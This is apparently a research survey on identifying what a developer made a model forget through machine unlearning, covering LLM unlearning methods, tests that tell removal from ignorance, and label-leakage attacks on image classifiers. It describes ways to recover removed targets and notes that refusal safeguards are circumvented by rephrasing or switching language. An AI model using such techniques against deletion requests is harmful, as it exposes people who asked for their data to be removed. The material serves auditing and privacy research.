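# Inferring what a language model was made to forget from the unlearned model alone

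## Unlearning and the investigator who has only the changed model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned a chosen part of its training data. Researchers first worked on it for classifiers, which sort images or records into categories. They later applied it to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), Yao, Xu and Liu counted themselves among the first to do so. The developer begins with an original model, picks a forget set (the examples whose knowledge should be removed) and usually a retain set (examples on which the model should stay as it was), and ends with an unlearned model.

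Most studies of unlearning test whether the knowledge is really gone. Someone who has only the unlearned model, and never saw the original or the forget set, has a different task, which is to work out what the developer removed. Being able to do this would help an outside auditor of a company that publishes little about its models. It would be bad for a person who asked a company to delete their records, because knowing that they made the request can reveal as much as the records did.

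### Why developers remove knowledge

Privacy law is one reason to make a model unlearn. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their data. As Lee, Huang and colleagues point out in *MUSE* (2024), these requests arrive one after another, each with a 30-day deadline, so a developer may have to unlearn repeatedly. Copyright is another reason, because authors have sued developers over the data used to train models, in cases such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. A third is to remove hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues argued that training a model to refuse dangerous questions is a weak safeguard because users find prompts that get around the refusal, whereas a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it.

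Unlearning targets vary widely in size. A privacy request may concern one person with a single Wikipedia article, the case Maini, Feng and colleagues had in mind in *TOFU* (2024). One test in MUSE is to remove the Harry Potter books. Li and colleagues try to remove much of what a model knows about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### Retraining and its substitutes

Exact unlearning means removing the forget set from the training data and retraining the model from scratch on the rest. For a large model, this takes too much compute to repeat for every request. Developers therefore use approximate unlearning, in which they briefly train the original model further, aiming for a model close to the one that retraining would have produced.

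It matters to the investigator whether the developer retrained the model or used approximate unlearning. A model retrained without the forget set has a gap, a topic on which it does worse than expected, but a model whose developer never collected the data has a similar gap. Approximate unlearning can leave additional traces, because training the model to suppress an answer may also change how it reacts to the question.

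Maini and colleagues tested whether approximately unlearned models differ from a model retrained on the retain set alone. For each forgotten question, they computed the probability each model gave several false answers relative to a paraphrase of the true one. They then compared the distributions of these ratios using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. When the forget set was 1% of the data, none of their four methods reached a p-value of 0.05, so the unlearned models remained easy to tell from the retrained one. Some methods did better on larger forget sets but left the model unusable. The test establishes that there is a difference to look for, but an investigator could not run it because it needs both the retrained model and the forget set.

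That difference can run in either direction. Lee and colleagues measured the loss, which rises as the model assigns a text lower probability. Too little unlearning leaves the loss on the forget set below the loss on comparable text the model never saw, and too much pushes it above. Seven of the eight algorithms they tested leaked badly, in one direction or the other, that the forget set had been in the training data. A layer-by-layer comparison in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) suggests why approximate methods make these errors. Unlearning changed very little in the first two-thirds of the layers, and the sharp divergence came only after that. It seems to have altered how the model turns stored knowledge into output while leaving most of that knowledge in place.

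### How the methods work

Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest approach. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights in small steps that lower the loss, while gradient ascent takes small steps that raise it, on the forget set only. These steps do not shrink once the answer has become improbable, so the model keeps drifting. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this failure catastrophic collapse. In one run by Yao and colleagues, the model answered both harmful and harmless questions with nonsense after about 1,000 batches.

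Gradient difference adds a counterweight. In the notation of Maini and colleagues, the developer trains the model to minimise

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

$w$ stands for the model's weights, $S_F$ for the forget set and $S_R$ for the retain set. $L(S, w)$ is the average loss over the question–answer pairs in a set $S$. For a single pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the correct answer, averaged over those tokens. Because of the minus sign, lowering $L_{\text{diff}}$ raises the loss on the forget set, while the second term keeps the loss on the retain set low. The first term has no lower bound, so training for too long can still ruin the model.

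Preference methods adapt the training that makes chatbots polite. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For unlearning, the rejected answer is the true one and the preferred answer is something like "I don't know". Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model. Its updates shrink as that probability falls, which let Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO's loss does not specify what the model should say instead of the old answer.

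Another family of methods changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Li and colleagues trained a model so that hazardous text pushed its activations in a chosen direction while activations on harmless text stayed the same. They called an early version CUT. Its successor is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes as a controlled disturbance within a few consecutive layers. CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, and by 1.5 points on a general exam.

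In LUNAR, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) choose the direction more carefully. They average the model's activations on prompts it cannot answer, such as a question about the capital of an invented country, and subtract its average activations on the forget set. They then retrain a single matrix in one layer so that questions from the forget set produce activations similar to those for unanswerable questions.

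Shen and colleagues asked differently treated copies of the same model for the effective date of a contract between two made-up companies, and the replies show how much these choices matter to an investigator. The true answer was 06-02-1998. A model retrained without the contract gave a wrong date, 05-09-2002, and the models treated with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO gave other wrong dates. The DPO model replied that it was not sure what the user was asking, and the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date. Shen and colleagues count the wrong dates as a defect, which is reasonable because an honest "I cannot determine" serves a user better. But an invented date looks like any other error, whereas a refusal departs from what the retrained model does and stands out if the model freely invents answers about other companies it has not encountered in training.

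### What the investigator can see

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) assume the least access in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. Their investigator can send prompts and read the replies but sees no token probabilities, because commercial services may expose only the generated text. The investigator also has a collection of retained prompts from which to gather names and question patterns. This helps considerably, and Au and colleagues concede that the search becomes much harder if the removed person appears nowhere in the collection.

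Li and colleagues assume an interface that also returns logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities. With full probabilities, an investigator can calculate the model's loss on any question paired with a proposed answer, which makes tests like the one in MUSE possible. Text-only and token-probability access both count as black-box access. White-box access means having the weights, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does, and it lets the investigator read activations and compute gradients (how the loss would change with each weight). Having the original model too would make the work easier, since the investigator could look for where the two models differ, but a developer who wants to keep a removal quiet is unlikely to hand over the earlier version.

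### Leaking the target without leaking the content

Suppose a hospital uses unlearning so that its assistant no longer connects one patient with HIV treatment. The assistant answers questions about the patient's appointments and about HIV drugs, and refuses only when a question names both the patient and the treatment. Au and colleagues use a similar case to distinguish content leakage, which is disclosure of the removed answer or text, from target leakage, which is disclosure of which topic, person or question the developer chose to remove. The hospital's assistant has leaked no content, but anyone who sees the refusal can still guess the association the hospital wanted to hide.

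In practice, an investigator may be able to recover the removed content or detect that it was removed, but not both. Using Targeted Active Search, a method that looks for refusals, Au and colleagues found that a model can suppress the removed answers completely and still reveal the questions. According to *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), a fact that unlearning removed in one language can often still be recovered in others. An investigator who gets the correct answer in a second language has the content, but no reason to think that anyone tried to remove it, unless the same question fails in the first.

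Results on target leakage also differ in how precisely they locate the target. From least to most precise, an investigator may learn only that a developer removed something, or may identify the domain (such as virology), the person or other entity, or the individual question. Maini and colleagues draw a similar distinction from the developer's side. Entity-level unlearning removes everything about a person, while instance-level unlearning removes the answer to one question about them. The scope of the removal limits how precise the investigator can be. If a developer removed a whole field, there is no individual question to find, and naming the field fully identifies the target.

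Many methods search a candidate pool, which is a list of topics, people or questions that is supposed to contain the removed one. FUMA, for instance, ranks the questions in such a pool. Although the result is a name either way, picking the right one from a list of fifty is much easier than producing it without a list.

### Test sets and scores

Most experiments draw on a handful of public test sets.

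| Test set | Material | What the model should forget |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 200 fictitious authors with 20 question–answer pairs each, written by GPT-4 | 2, 10 or 20 of the authors |
| RWKU | Questions about 200 real, famous people | A chosen person |
| PISTOL | Questions about contracts between made-up companies | The contract between a particular pair |
| DUSK | Forget and retain sets that share some of their facts | Only the facts peculiar to the forget set |
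| WMDP | 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge of a whole field |

Invented people and companies give the experimenter control. TOFU's fictional authors appear in no model's training data until the experimenters add them, so the exact source of the knowledge is on record. These tests differ somewhat from real cases, because the model learns the facts in a brief round of extra training just before it has to unlearn them, whereas a real person's details may be scattered across the original training text. RWKU and WMDP test the removal of knowledge acquired from that original text.

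WMDP's questions only measure how much knowledge was removed. The forget set consists of separate documents, which Li and colleagues gathered from biology papers and GitHub, and recent work such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still trains on the corpora that come with the benchmark. An investigator who notices that a model fails WMDP's biosecurity questions has found the domain but has not recovered any of the documents in the forget set.

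Researchers often score a ranking by recall@k, the share of trials in which the true target is among the k highest-ranked candidates. This score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates. If the model was made to forget one of TOFU's 200 authors, random ranking gives a recall@10 of 5%, but with only 20 candidates it would give 50%.

When a method returns a set of items instead of a ranking, precision is the share of those items that belong to the forget set. Au and colleagues pair it with plain recall, the share of the forget set that the method found. If the forget set holds 20 questions and the investigator names 30, of which 15 are right, precision is 50% and recall is 75%. Au and colleagues care more about recall, since a false alarm does an attacker little harm. An auditor about to accuse a developer of hiding something would probably care more about precision.

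## When a gap in knowledge is evidence of deliberate removal

Suppose a model cannot say where a politician was born. The developer may have removed the fact, but language models also fail on many facts that nobody removed. A gap is evidence of unlearning only to the extent that unlearning makes the gap more likely than ordinary causes do.

### Five explanations of a gap

Apart from unlearning, a gap in a model's knowledge has four common causes. The developer may have filtered the subject out of the training data. The fact may have been so rare in the data that the model never learned it. Safety training may make the model refuse a question that it could answer. Or the question may be too hard for a model of that size.

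| Explanation | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Removed by unlearning | The model gives the true answer a lower probability than an ignorant model would, and relearns it quickly |
| Filtered from the training data | The model knows little about a subject that is common on the web, relearns it slowly, and can use facts about it that the prompt supplies |
| Rare in the training data | The model does equally badly on other topics that are just as rare |
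| Refused by safety training | The model declines a whole class of risky requests, and the answer comes out when the request takes another form |
| Too hard for the model | The model fails equally hard questions on topics it knows well, and answers easy questions on this one |

Data filtering is the hardest cause of a gap to tell from unlearning, because it is also deliberate and produces much the same scores. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the training documents. The filtered models did badly on biosecurity questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities, which is also the result developers want from unlearning.

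The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous facts when a prompt contained them. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text, gave some protection against that. An investigator with only black-box access could therefore give the model a passage containing the answer to a question and check whether it answers correctly. Failure would suggest that someone had altered the model after training, but success wouldn't rule this out, since other unlearning methods may not affect the model's ability to use information in a prompt.

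A model that refuses a question may still know the answer. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, then taught them to reply "I don't know" to questions about some of the people. Given the start of a biography instead of a question, the same models still filled in the missing details with at least 98% accuracy. Asking for a completion can therefore distinguish a suppressed fact from one the model never learned. Unlearning and safety training can both leave the knowledge in place, so to tell them apart the investigator has to look at which questions the model refuses. Safety training would explain a refusal to discuss nerve agents, but not why a model withholds one politician's birthplace and gives everyone else's.

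### How much the model should have known

A model has a gap in its knowledge only if it knows less about a subject than expected. An investigator can estimate the expected level from other models, or from how often the relevant facts appear in the kind of text developers train on.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. As the count increased from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large model with public training data, rose from 25% to above 55%. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents about the subject alone did not predict accuracy. It is therefore unsurprising for a model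 to lack an obscure fact about a famous person, even if nobody removed it.

Rare questions might also be harder, which would make two of the five explanations difficult to tell apart. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human annotators, who were given the background text and did best on the rare questions. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many such documents and barely changed on those that had had few. The removal of information about a private individual is therefore very hard to detect, because the model would probably have answered questions about that person incorrectly anyway.

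Outsiders rarely have a developer's training data, but public text may be an adequate substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts across five public collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

A formula for the expected level comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored each reference for accuracy and relevance. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the best fit was

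$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of about 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on a topic with a hundred. Suppose the model scores 0.10 on both. Its score on the common topic is 0.47 below the prediction, more than twice the formula's typical error in that range, while its score on the rare topic is only 0.08 below, which is ordinary scatter.

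The formula explains only 60% of the variation, and only for scholarly references. Models of equal size differed by up to 0.23 because developers had trained them differently. A low score on one topic is thus hard to interpret until the investigator has seen how the same model scores on other topics of similar frequency.

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) looks up answers in the fully public training set of nanochat, a family of small models. When the answer was missing from that set, a model with 1.9 billion parameters was right about 1% of the time. When it was present, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for those found in five or fewer. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, stayed below 1% by exact match even on questions whose answers were in the data, and how often an answer appeared made no difference. These questions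 were too hard for the smallest models, which counting documents alone would not have shown.

A model can lose even a common fact by accident. According to *LMEnt* (2025), models lost some facts during ordinary training that had appeared more than 1,000 times, and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. Anyone who tests enough common facts will therefore find a few that the model lost without deliberate removal.

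How often a fact appears in training also affects how thoroughly it is unlearned. Krishnan and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove one detail, the employer, from two groups of biographies, one of which had appeared ten times as often in training as the other. The model then failed questions about both groups, but it still completed the frequent biographies about 20 percentage points more accurately than the rarer ones. So when the removed facts were common in the training data, the gaps are most conspicuous and the investigator has the best chance of finding traces of those facts.

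### Removed, or never learned?

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) examines which tests can tell removal from ignorance, using models with a known history. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of invented people, drawn from a list of 12, and then applied unlearning to 48 of those people. Kaleem trained other copies without those 48 people. To make a further group of suppressed copies, Kaleem froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to hide the answers, which guarantees that the facts remain in the lower layers.

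Wrong answers barely distinguished copies that had suppressed the facts from copies that had never learned them. Kaleem compared models by AUROC, the chance that a random score from one model exceeds a random score from the other, where 0.5 means the scores do not distinguish the models. The AUROC for accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.58.

The probability of the true city did much better. In GPT-2, copies never trained on a person gave that person's city an average log-probability of −9 nats, while two copies treated with NPO gave it −33 and −36. (A nat is a factor of about 2.7, so a drop of eight nats makes an answer about 3,000 times less likely.) A model never trained on a person should not tend to rank the true city below the other eleven. Unlearning lowers the true city's probability, often below its level in a never-taught model, which happened in 83% to 90% of comparisons.

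Part of the drop in probability is general damage. NPO lowered the log-probability of the correct city by 10 to 17 nats even for people whom no copy of the model had ever learned about. For the forgotten people, it fell by a further 8 to 10 nats in GPT-2 and 13 to 32 nats in Qwen3. An investigator who saw only the total drop could mistake general damage for evidence that a particular person had been deliberately removed.

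The test also needs a matching model that never learned the fact, which an investigator will not have. A rough substitute would be to check whether a suspected true answer ranks below false ones more often than chance, and whether the same happens with other unfamiliar names. It may not work as well on a large model with real, overlapping facts as on these small models with one-word answers.

An investigator with access to the weights can also retrain the model on the suspected topic and measure how quickly it learns. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had once had it. However, some of the fast relearners had lost the skill only because the experimenters stopped training them on it. Fast relearning therefore shows that the model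 once had the knowledge, but not whether anyone removed it deliberately.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence still. In models with 300 million parameters trained on web text, the same comparison for a rule of grammar gave ratios from 0.8 to 2.7, so having once known the rule sometimes brought no advantage. In *UNO* (2025), unlearned image generators recovered handwritten digits less readily than a retrained generator did, but recovered celebrity faces more readily. Networks in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) at first relearned most suppressed rules much faster than they would have learned them from scratch, but lost this advantage after long fine-tuning. A developer who keeps training a model after the unlearning may therefore erase the trace unintentionally.

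Examining activations gives mixed results too. In Kaleem's experiments, simple classifiers reading the activations found no more trace of the cities in models treated with NPO or RMU than in models that had never learned them, although the treated models relearned the cities faster. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, instead subtract a model's activations on an anonymised question from its activations on the original, which names the subject. Across many questions, these differences point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

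This separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models that Peleg and colleagues tried. But these are the two extremes of how well known a subject can be, and most people whom a developer might remove fall between them. Peleg and colleagues concede that the proper comparison, a model trained on data known to exclude the subject, was too expensive for them. And if their method finds knowledge behind a refusal, it cannot show whether safety training or unlearning caused the refusal.

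### From a flagged topic to a probability

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an observation $E$ favours removal over ignorance:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(E \mid \text{removed})}{P(E \mid \text{never learned})}$$

If the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is 1, the observation is not evidence for or against removal. Judging by Kaleem's accuracy scores, $\Lambda$ is about 1 for a wrong answer. If $\Lambda$ is above 1, the investigator multiplies the prior odds of removal by it. Those prior odds are low for any one topic in a search through many, so the resulting odds may be low too.

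Suppose a developer removed one of 1,000 topics, and a test flags the removed topic 95% of the time and any other topic 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is high, at 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, but the test will also flag about 20 of the other 999 topics on average. The odds that a flagged topic is the removed one are therefore 47.5 to 999, a probability of about 4.5%.

If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, the two ratios multiply to about 2,256, and the probability for a topic that both tests flag rises to about 69%. Fewer than one topic in the whole list should be wrongly flagged by both.

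The two tests' errors are rarely independent. Suppose the false alarms all come from 40 rare topics, and each test flags each of these topics half the time because the model knows little about them. The first test still raises 20 false alarms, as before. But both tests will now flag about 10 of the 40 topics, compared with 0.4 if their errors were independent, and the probability that a topic with two flags was deliberately removed is only about 8%. Rewording the question, asking it in French or asking for a different fact about the same person has the same problem, because the topic is still rare. It is better to compare each topic only with others of similar frequency, or to choose a second test that rarity does not affect, such as one that detects answers less probable than they would be if the model simply didn't know them.

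The example also assumes that the developer removed something and that the removed topic is on the list. An auditor who gives this only a one in ten chance starts from odds of 1 to 9,999 for a given topic. If two independent tests then flag that topic, the probability that it was removed is about 18%, which is reason to look further but hardly enough for an accusation.

### The model that never saw the data

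Could a developer unlearn so well that no test would help? Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, wrote down what this would take. Let $w$ be the weights of a model trained on the full data $D$, let $S$ be the unlearning procedure, and let $f$ be anything an investigator might compute from the result. Their condition is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D)\,\big\|\,P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r)\big) = 0$$

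$D_r$ is the data without the forget set, and $S_0$ is a procedure that does not use the forget set. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they match. So whatever the investigator measures, an unlearned model must give the same distribution of results as a model that was never trained on the forget set. If this holds for the weights, it holds for every $f$, because no calculation on the weights can reveal a difference they don't contain.

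In terms of the likelihood ratio, the condition sets $\Lambda$ to 1 for every test of "removed" against "never in the data". A model that meets the condition can still leak information, because it still lacks the knowledge. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained image classifiers without an entire class, the new models misclassified every image of that class. When they left out only 100 images of a class, the retrained models misclassified 15% of those images in one data set and 19% in another, slightly worse than on ordinary test images. The gap can be total or nearly invisible, depending on how much a model can learn about the same thing from the remaining data.

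A visible gap in a model's knowledge is stronger evidence of deliberate removal when it is less likely to have arisen by accident. A developer could easily miss the only short article associated with a person, so a model's ignorance of that person doesn't suggest that anyone removed the information. But a developer training a model on the web would not miss the Harry Potter books by chance, so a model that knew nothing of them would be suspicious however cleanly the developer had retrained it. An investigator could not tell whether the developer had filtered the books out or unlearned them, but could be fairly sure that someone had chosen to do one or the other.

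Approximate unlearning seldom meets the condition, and trying too hard to forget an example can make it easier to notice. Golatkar and colleagues called this a "Streisand effect". They argued that an earlier definition of forgetting, based on changes in the loss, did not describe real forgetting and could produce this effect. The name comes from a 2003 lawsuit, recounted in *Censorship is Futile* (2014), in which Barbra Streisand tried to have an aerial photograph of her Malibu house removed from an activist's website. She lost, and the publicity brought the site more than a million visitors.

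In one demonstration, a classifier retrained without certain images was less confident about them than the original model, as expected for unfamiliar images. Training the original model on random labels for those images instead made its predictions cluster near random guessing, unlike the retrained model's. An even cruder method, deleting the class from the final layer, made the model get all 100 forgotten images wrong, whereas the retrained models got fewer than 20% wrong.

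*Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly that any large difference from a model retrained without the forgotten samples may reveal those samples. Some unlearning methods do not aim to avoid such a difference. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), for example, steers a model towards wrong predictions with equally low confidence on the forget set, so that its output no longer depends on the true label. This protects the label, but if the model is normally confident about new images, uniformly low confidence on a few images would single them out.

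Unlearning also pushed the true city far below the level expected from ignorance in Kaleem's language models. A developer who judges success by how badly the model does on the forget set has an incentive to keep going past that level, though each further step hides the answer only slightly better and makes the target easier to spot. Golatkar and colleagues knew which images to look at when they compared confidence, but an investigator has to pick them out of everything else on which the model has low confidence, so the base rates apply again.

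## Finding the removed class in image classifiers

The base rate is much higher when the list of possible answers is short. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, and if its developer unlearned a whole class, that class is on the list. The test that gave a flagged topic among 1,000 a 4.5% chance of being the removed one would give a flagged class among ten a chance of about 84% (odds of 47.5 to 9).

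Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, tried to identify the removed class from the unlearned classifier alone. They used four image datasets with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They removed either one class or three, using five methods. The first two were retraining and gradient ascent (which they call negative gradient). In the third, they fine-tuned the classifier on the retained images until it lost the rest, and in the fourth, they trained it on the forget set with random wrong labels. The fifth was amnesiac unlearning, in which the developer logs how each example changes the weights during training and later subtracts the changes caused by the forget set.

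### Comparing final-layer weights

Most layers of a classifier turn an image into features, a list of numbers describing it, and the final layer uses those features to compute a score for each class. In the weight-based attacks, an investigator with white-box access copies the unlearned classifier, freezes every layer except the last and retrains that one from scratch on a small batch of images. The investigator repeats this many times, using images from retained classes in some runs and from a class missing from the classifier's training data in others. Final layers trained on retained classes should resemble the classifier's own final layer more closely than those trained on a missing class.

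Zheng and colleagues measure the resemblance with a dot product. To show why this should work, they assume a squared-error loss and whitened features, meaning features rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. Training then arrives at

$$w = \mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)] = \mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, $y$ for its label and $w$ for the final-layer weights. Whitening turns that matrix into the identity, so the inverse disappears and the weights are an average of the features, weighted by label. A layer trained on a sample of retained images has nearly the same average, so its dot product with $w$ is close to $\|w\|^2$, which is positive. For a layer trained on the missing class, the dot product is zero if the two averages are at right angles.

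The proof assumes the right angles, but real images are unlikely to satisfy this assumption because a removed class such as cats shares features with dogs. In the experiments, the dot products were still lower for removed classes than for retained ones, and the difference was especially clear on CIFAR-10.

The investigator then has to separate the low dot products from the high ones. K-means clustering splits them into two groups, while Youden's index picks the cut-off with the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. Another version of the attack subtracts one set of weights from the other and feeds the differences to a decision tree. Youden's index and the decision tree both need examples labelled as removed or retained, which the investigator would probably have to produce by removing known classes from other classifiers.

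All of these attacks require images of the suspected class, and an investigator who has such images hardly needs the weights. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that someone with images of every class could run them through the classifier and see which class it gets wrong. They object that outsiders can rarely get much of the real training data, but a few images would be enough. Their retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly labeled about 78% of images from retained classes and almost none from the removed class, so the chance of five errors in a row on a typical retained class is below one in a thousand.

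### Synthesising an input for each class

An investigator with no images can generate artificial ones from the classifier. With white-box access, the investigator starts from random noise and uses gradients to adjust the pixels to maximise the probability the classifier gives to one class. Penalties keep the pixel values small and neighbouring pixels similar. The investigator repeats this from several random starts for each class and keeps the best result for that class.

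The finished images look like noise to a person, but the classifier is highly confident about those made for retained classes. It is much less confident about those made for the removed class, even after retraining. A retrained classifier has seen no image with the removed label, so its training only lowered that label's score.

Zheng and colleagues pick out the odd class in two ways. Let $p_c$ be the highest probability in the classifier's output for the image made for class $c$. The threshold rule marks the class as removed if

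$$p_c < \mu - \alpha\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values over all classes, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the investigator chooses. The entropy rule sorts the full lists of output probabilities into two clusters and marks the cluster with the higher average entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share.

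With black-box access, the investigator can use a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. The investigator generates a population of random images, queries the classifier for the probability of the chosen class, and splices together the images that score best. Small random changes to the pixels add variety, and the top images pass unchanged into the next round. The method needs no training data or weights, but the interface has to return probabilities.

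### How often the attacks succeeded

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four image sets. In every column except the last, one class was removed. The last column averages over all five unlearning methods.

| Attack | Access and data | Negative gradient | Fine-tuning | Random labels | Amnesiac | Retraining | Three classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, Youden's index | Weights, some images | 81.5 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 84.8 | 90.8 | 88.2 |
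| Dot product, k-means | Weights, some images | 80.1 | 83.5 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Weight difference, decision tree | Weights, some images | 90.3 | 90.3 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 93.8 | 96.1 |
| Gradient synthesis, threshold | Weights | 92.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 91.2 |
| Gradient synthesis, entropy | Weights | 92.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.2 |
| Genetic synthesis, threshold | Output probabilities | 77.9 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 75.9 |
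| Genetic synthesis, entropy | Output probabilities | 77.8 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 71.4 | 74.0 |

These figures are less impressive than they look because guessing can score well above the 50% that Zheng and colleagues assume. Their measure of success is the share of classes that an attack correctly labels as removed or retained. When one class in ten is missing, an investigator who always answers "nothing removed" scores 90%, and one who names a single class at random scores 82% on average.

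The genetic attack does worse than either, but it isn't necessarily useless. An investigator who flags the right class along with two wrong ones also scores only 80%, the same as one who misses the right class and flags a single wrong one, and you can't tell from the success rate which happened. With three classes removed, "nothing removed" scores 70%, which the genetic attack barely beats. The gradient attack's score of 100% means that it sorted every class correctly. For the weight comparisons, 50% may be the right baseline if Zheng and colleagues scored equal numbers of auxiliary models of each kind. They plot 200 of each for SVHN.

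Results also varied with the dataset. The weight comparisons came close to 100% on SVHN and CIFAR-10 in most settings but did much worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The dot product with Youden's index averaged 86% overall, so if it was near 100% on the first two sets, it averaged about 72% on the other two. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the assumptions in their proof, which hold better for some data than for others. However, they used ResNet-18 for SVHN and CIFAR-10 and the smaller, older LeNet for the other two, so the network may matter as much as the images. Gradient synthesis exceeded 80% on all four sets, and genetic synthesis did best on SVHN.

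Negative gradient was the hardest unlearning method for the white-box attacks, though for the decision tree it tied with fine-tuning. Incomplete forgetting may partly explain this, because the classifiers still recognised 29% of the removed images on SVHN and 17% on CIFAR-10. MNIST classifiers retrained without a digit still recognised 28% of its images, which is hard to explain if the digit was really absent from training.

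Gradient synthesis also fails when too many classes are removed. On retrained SVHN classifiers, its success dropped sharply once Zheng and colleagues removed more than four of the ten classes. The threshold rule may explain why. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, retained classes reach a confidence of 0.99 and removed classes reach 0.50. With four classes removed, the threshold is about 0.55 and the rule identifies all four. With five removed, the threshold falls to 0.50 and the rule identifies none, because low confidence is no longer unusual. The genetic attack's success declined after seven classes were removed, while the weight comparisons continued to work throughout.

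Retraining did not protect the developer from gradient synthesis, even though it meets Golatkar and colleagues' strict condition for forgetting. Developers normally train a ten-output digit classifier on all ten digits, so the unused output is strong evidence of a removal. The developer could delete the output too, but a digit classifier without a 7 would be just as conspicuous. If the classifier identified employees' faces instead, a missing employee would be harder to spot.

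### What the original model adds

Earlier attacks assumed that the investigator could query the classifier before and after unlearning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, used both versions to test whether a developer had deleted a particular record. Their attacker first trains a model on other data, deletes some records from that data and retrains the model. The attacker then trains a second classifier to recognize how the model's output for a record changes when that record is deleted. Finally, the attacker submits the suspected record to both versions of the target and gives the two outputs to the second classifier, which predicts whether the record was deleted.

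On a decision tree that had not overfitted its training data, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.89. An ordinary membership test, which used only the original model's output, stayed close to 0.5, so deleting the record had exposed it. The attack stopped working when the model returned only its predicted label.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, infer the class without having any of the deleted images. They query the original classifier repeatedly to build ten artificial images per class, each of which it assigns to that class with a confidence above 99.9%. They then submit the same images to the unlearned classifier and compute the average fall in confidence for each class $c$:

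$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_{\text{original}}(c \mid x_i) - p_{\text{unlearned}}(c \mid x_i)\big)$$

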